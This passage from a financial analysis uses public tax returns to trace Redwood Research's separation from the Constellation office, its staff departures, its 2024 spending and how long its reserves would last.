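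GrantExec lists two grants from Redwood in 2023, totaling $5,095,655, and puts the smaller at $200,000. The larger was therefore $4,895,655, which exactly matches Constellation's contributions for that year. This means Constellation had no other donor in 2023, and adding its contributions to Redwood's would count the same money twice.

GrantExec doesn't name the recipient of the $200,000, but Schedule I of Redwood's 2023 return should. It can't have been a second gift to Constellation, because the contributions Constellation received are too small to include it. The remaining $2,000 in grants is too small to need listing.

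The source of the $4.34 million is only partly clear. Open Philanthropy's grant for the shared office accounts for $3.0 million, which leaves $1.34 million. Redwood reported no donor-restricted net assets at the end of 2022, so if the whole sum was donor-restricted, the rest also arrived in 2023. But the only other gifts Redwood received that year were $5.3 million in general support from Open Philanthropy and $1,098,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and neither matches the remainder. The exact figure, $4,341,360, looks more like an account balance than a gift. Redwood may have used "restricted" loosely, for everything it had set aside for the office.

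Much of this money was still unspent at the end of the year. Constellation took in $5.96 million in 2023, including fees, and spent $2.81 million, leaving a surplus of $3.15 million. If Redwood had kept the office, most of what it gave away would have stayed in its own reserves for the time being.

Adding Constellation's $2.81 million to Redwood's running costs gives $10.31 million for the lab and the office together. This total is fairer to compare with 2022 than Redwood's costs alone, and it is 19% lower than the 2022 figure. So roughly half of the 2023 fall in Redwood's running costs was spending that had moved to Constellation's books, and the rest was a real cut.

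### Who moved to Constellation

Officers' pay suggests when the two organisations separated. In 2023 Redwood paid Nate Thomas $183,333, exactly eight months of a $275,000 salary, and James Bregan, who had run the office's operations, $145,833, exactly seven months of a $250,000 salary. Those salaries look right because Constellation paid Thomas $274,975 and Bregan $249,664 in 2024, according to LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. So Bregan probably moved to Constellation's payroll at the start of August 2023 and Thomas a month later.

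If Constellation's other spending began at about the same time, it spent $2.81 million in four or five months, a rate of $6.7 million to $8.4 million a year. That is higher than the $4.25 million for 2022 implied by the estimate that a third of Redwood's money was spent on the office. The office may have grown, the new organisation may have had large start-up costs, or it may have begun paying bills before it had a payroll.

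William Zito, the chief operating officer, received $78,138 from Redwood and $50,341 from Constellation in 2023. The sum is less than half of his 2022 pay, so he must have left or cut his hours, although Redwood gave no end date for him. Each return includes the officers' benefits from both organisations, so adding the two totals would count the benefits twice.

In its 2024 return, Redwood listed Thomas as board chair and Bregan as secretary and treasurer, and reported that neither received pay from Redwood or any related organisation. Both had full-time salaries from Constellation. Redwood evidently treated Constellation as a related organisation in 2023, when it reported their pay from there, but in 2024 it reported having none. The IRS test depends largely on control, and sharing a chair doesn't establish that. Perhaps Redwood controlled Constellation's board at first and later gave that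 up.

Redwood and Constellation were still close day to day. They had the same address in 2024, and the phone number for the person who kept Redwood's books was Constellation's.

### Which researchers left

In its 2023 Form 990, Redwood listed five technical staff among its best-paid employees. All of them except Ryan Greenblatt left during the year. ProPublica gives the end dates as June for Daniel Ziegler and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, July for Evgenia Nitishinskaya and November for Kshitij Sachan.

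Tao Lin and Timothy Bauman were on the 2022 list but not the 2023 one, so each must have earned no more than the $171,449 that Redwood paid Goldowsky-Dill. That is about seven months' pay for Lin at his 2022 rate, and nearly eight for Bauman. They too had probably left or were working much less. Of the five best-paid researchers of 2022, Greenblatt seems to have been the only one who worked at Redwood full time throughout 2023.

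Redwood reported 38 employees in 2022 and six in 2024. Some of the 38 went to Constellation, which reported 13 employees in 2023. Anyone who changed payrolls that year is counted at both organisations, so their numbers can't simply be added.

### Why they left

The tax returns show when these people left but not why. Redwood might have dismissed them, they might have resigned, or their contracts might have run out. Their pay doesn't help much either. Nitishinskaya left in July but received $197,187 that year, nearly as much as in the whole of 2022. Severance would explain that, but so would a raise, a payout of unused leave, or a 2022 figure that covered only part of the year.

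*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous critique from the spring of 2023, complained that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers and said it had dismissed some of its more experienced research staff. A commenter reasonably asked whether those people had been fired or had quit, which is far more common. The critique predates all the end dates in the 2023 return, so its claim is not evidence about the four people listed there.

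Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who lead Redwood, said in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, that they had lost confidence in their main line of research by the end of 2022. They spent the first half of 2023 looking for a better one, and several projects came to nothing. The project that finally worked took an average of two or three people about four months. Greenblatt thought that many projects go faster when very few people own all the work.

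They also said that after finishing that project's paper, in late 2023, they seriously considered closing Redwood and taking jobs at AI companies. Staff who asked about job security were told frankly that their jobs were not at all secure.

This helps explain why Redwood shrank. It had hired a team for research its leaders no longer believed in, and then found that its best work needed only a few people. But most of the listed departures came before the plan to close, so the plan can't have caused them, and neither man's account explains why any particular person left.

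### Spending in 2024

Redwood's 2024 return is the first to cover a full year without the office. It reports $2.92 million in expenses, most of which went to a few items.

| Expense in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transfer to Constellation | $679,955 |
| Pay and benefits of the chief executive and chief scientist | $606,075 |
| Office expenses | $569,932 |
| Other contractors | $337,323 |
| Information technology | $269,966 |
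| Other salaries | $136,144 |
| Membership dues | $121,359 |
| Payroll taxes and other benefits | $99,955 |
| Everything else | $101,789 |

The largest item, unrelated to that year's research, was the transfer of a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of improvements to the rented office, both of which Redwood described as "deemed to belong" to Constellation after the separation. Redwood recorded only $9,659 in gifts in 2024, so it must have received the $250,000 earlier, unless it treated the money as Constellation's from the start and never recorded it as income. Redwood had already paid for the improvements, so transferring them used no cash in 2024.

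Thomas ran the organisation that received this transfer and chaired the board of the one that made it. Redwood's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose any financial interest in a transaction, and a majority of the directors without such an interest must approve it. Redwood had three voting directors at the end of the year and classed two of them as independent. The return doesn't include the board's vote. The transfer looks more like the last step of the separation than a new favour, but the main evidence for that is Redwood's own wording.

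Pay, benefits and payroll taxes came to $842,174, or 38% of running costs. Greenblatt, by then chief scientist, earned $314,922, and Shlegeris, the chief executive, earned $272,164. Both figures are within $11 of the year before, even though Redwood had become much smaller.

Redwood paid a total of $623,121 to DigitalOcean, Lambda and OpenAI, which was another 28% of its running costs and more than it spent on its two leaders.

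The membership dues are probably what Redwood paid for desks at Constellation. Redwood spent $7,932 on occupancy in 2024, compared with $2.07 million in 2022, yet it gave Constellation's address as its own, and Constellation charges for the use of its space. Redwood didn't name the recipient of the dues, but no other explanation fits such a large amount as well. If this is right, leaving the office business cut Redwood's premises costs by more than 90%. Siviq lists the dues only in the raw data below its main table.

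Redwood reported six employees and filed 15 information returns, the forms that US organisations use mainly to report payments to contractors. Some of the forms may have been for people who worked only a few days, but one contractor, Aryan Bhatt, led one of Redwood's main projects and was at times the only person on it full time, according to Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

### A year almost without gifts

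Redwood received $9,659 in gifts in 2024, down from $9.4 million the year before. With $12,401 in miscellaneous income, its total revenue for 2024 was $22,060. The drop does not necessarily mean that its funders had stopped supporting it, even taken together with the departures of Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra from the board.

A better explanation is that Redwood didn't need the money. It began 2024 with $8.30 million in net assets, enough for 3.7 years at its 2024 running costs. Open Philanthropy had sized its earlier grants for a much larger organisation, and Redwood had already booked them in full. Redwood's leaders were also thinking of closing it, so they had little reason to ask for more. Redwood reported no fundraising costs in 2024, which fits this explanation, though many charities that raise money also report none.

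Tax returns don't record failed applications, so Redwood may have asked for funding and been turned down. But Open Philanthropy later recommended another grant, so it had not permanently stopped supporting Redwood.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund Constellation after the separation. Its website lists $3.2 million in general support and two more grants that total $16.75 million. Constellation's 2024 revenue was $12.6 million according to LucidoData and $13.1 million according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*. Both sources list its assets as $18.3 million, almost three times Redwood's. Constellation Institute says it now runs programmes to train people and start new organisations, as well as its research centre.

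### Why net assets fell by only $1.8 million

Redwood spent $2,900,438 more than it took in during 2024, but its net assets fell by only $1,801,373. The difference is the unexplained $1,099,065 "book/tax" adjustment. The wording suggests that Redwood made the adjustment so the return would match its own accounts, perhaps to correct a mistake from an earlier year.

Redwood's cash and savings rose from $5.63 million to $6.06 million during 2024. Some of its expenses required no cash that year, such as depreciation, bills it had paid in advance and the office improvements it gave away. Even after allowing for these, about $2.5 million in cash must have come from something other than 2024 revenue.

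At the end of 2023 Redwood reported $5.96 million in "other assets" and $3.67 million in "other liabilities". Constellation is the most likely source of both. A year later Redwood reported no "other liabilities", and the only asset left on that line was a $426,334 balance with Constellation. The two organisations were probably settling what they owed each other, and one may have transferred a lease to the other at the same time.

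Constellation's own figures don't fit this neatly. It had $4.48 million in assets at the end of 2023 and a surplus of $3.15 million since its founding, so it should have owed about $1.33 million in total, well short of $2.5 million. Redwood may have made the adjustment to deal with some of the gap.

The adjustment is also within $1,100 of the $1,098,000 grant that Redwood received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. The match could easily be chance, because Redwood had already counted that grant as income, but an accountant with access to the books might check it first.

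Whatever the cause, it matters less for Redwood's reserves than its size suggests. At the end of 2024, cash and savings made up 93% of Redwood's $6.50 million in net assets. Redwood listed about $5.0 million of that as cash and non-interest-bearing accounts, and it reported no investment income. At 4% interest, $5.0 million would have earned about $200,000 a year, enough to pay a good part of a researcher's salary.

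### How long the reserves would last

At the 2024 spending rate of $2.24 million a year, $6.50 million would last about 2.9 years, until late November 2027. That rate excludes grants to other organisations, assuming the transfers to Constellation are finished. If Redwood gave away as much every year as it did in 2024, the money would last 2.2 years. Cash and savings alone would last 2.7 years.

The weakest assumption is that spending stays the same. Redwood spent unusually little in 2024, and it had recently considered closing. A few more researchers at Greenblatt's salary, each with a computing budget, would add well over a million dollars a year. If running costs doubled, the reserves would have run out in mid-2026.

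Redwood has since received at least one new grant. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1 million for work with outside researchers on technical AI safety projects. The money came through a 2025 request for proposals, so it probably belongs in the 2025 accounts. It would pay for about six months at the 2024 rate, but the new collaborations presumably bring new costs, so the grant may not have made the reserves last any longer.

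Redwood was still active in November 2026. According to its home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, it was advising governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The page contains no appeal for donations. Redwood's chief scientist also took part in a joint investigation with the evaluator METR, published in August 2026.

The advisory work could bring in new income if clients pay for it. Redwood reported no fees for services in 2024, so any such income would be easy to see in the 2025 return. Redwood may have extended the deadline for that return to mid-November. The IRS received Constellation's 2023 return on 15 November 2024, at the end of its extension.

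Redwood's 2025 return has not appeared yet, but Redwood is still operating, which puts a rough limit on what it has spent. Its reserves and the $1.1 million grant total $7.6 million, which would have covered about $3.9 million a year from January 2025 to early December 2026. If Redwood has spent more than that, it has raised money from somewhere else.
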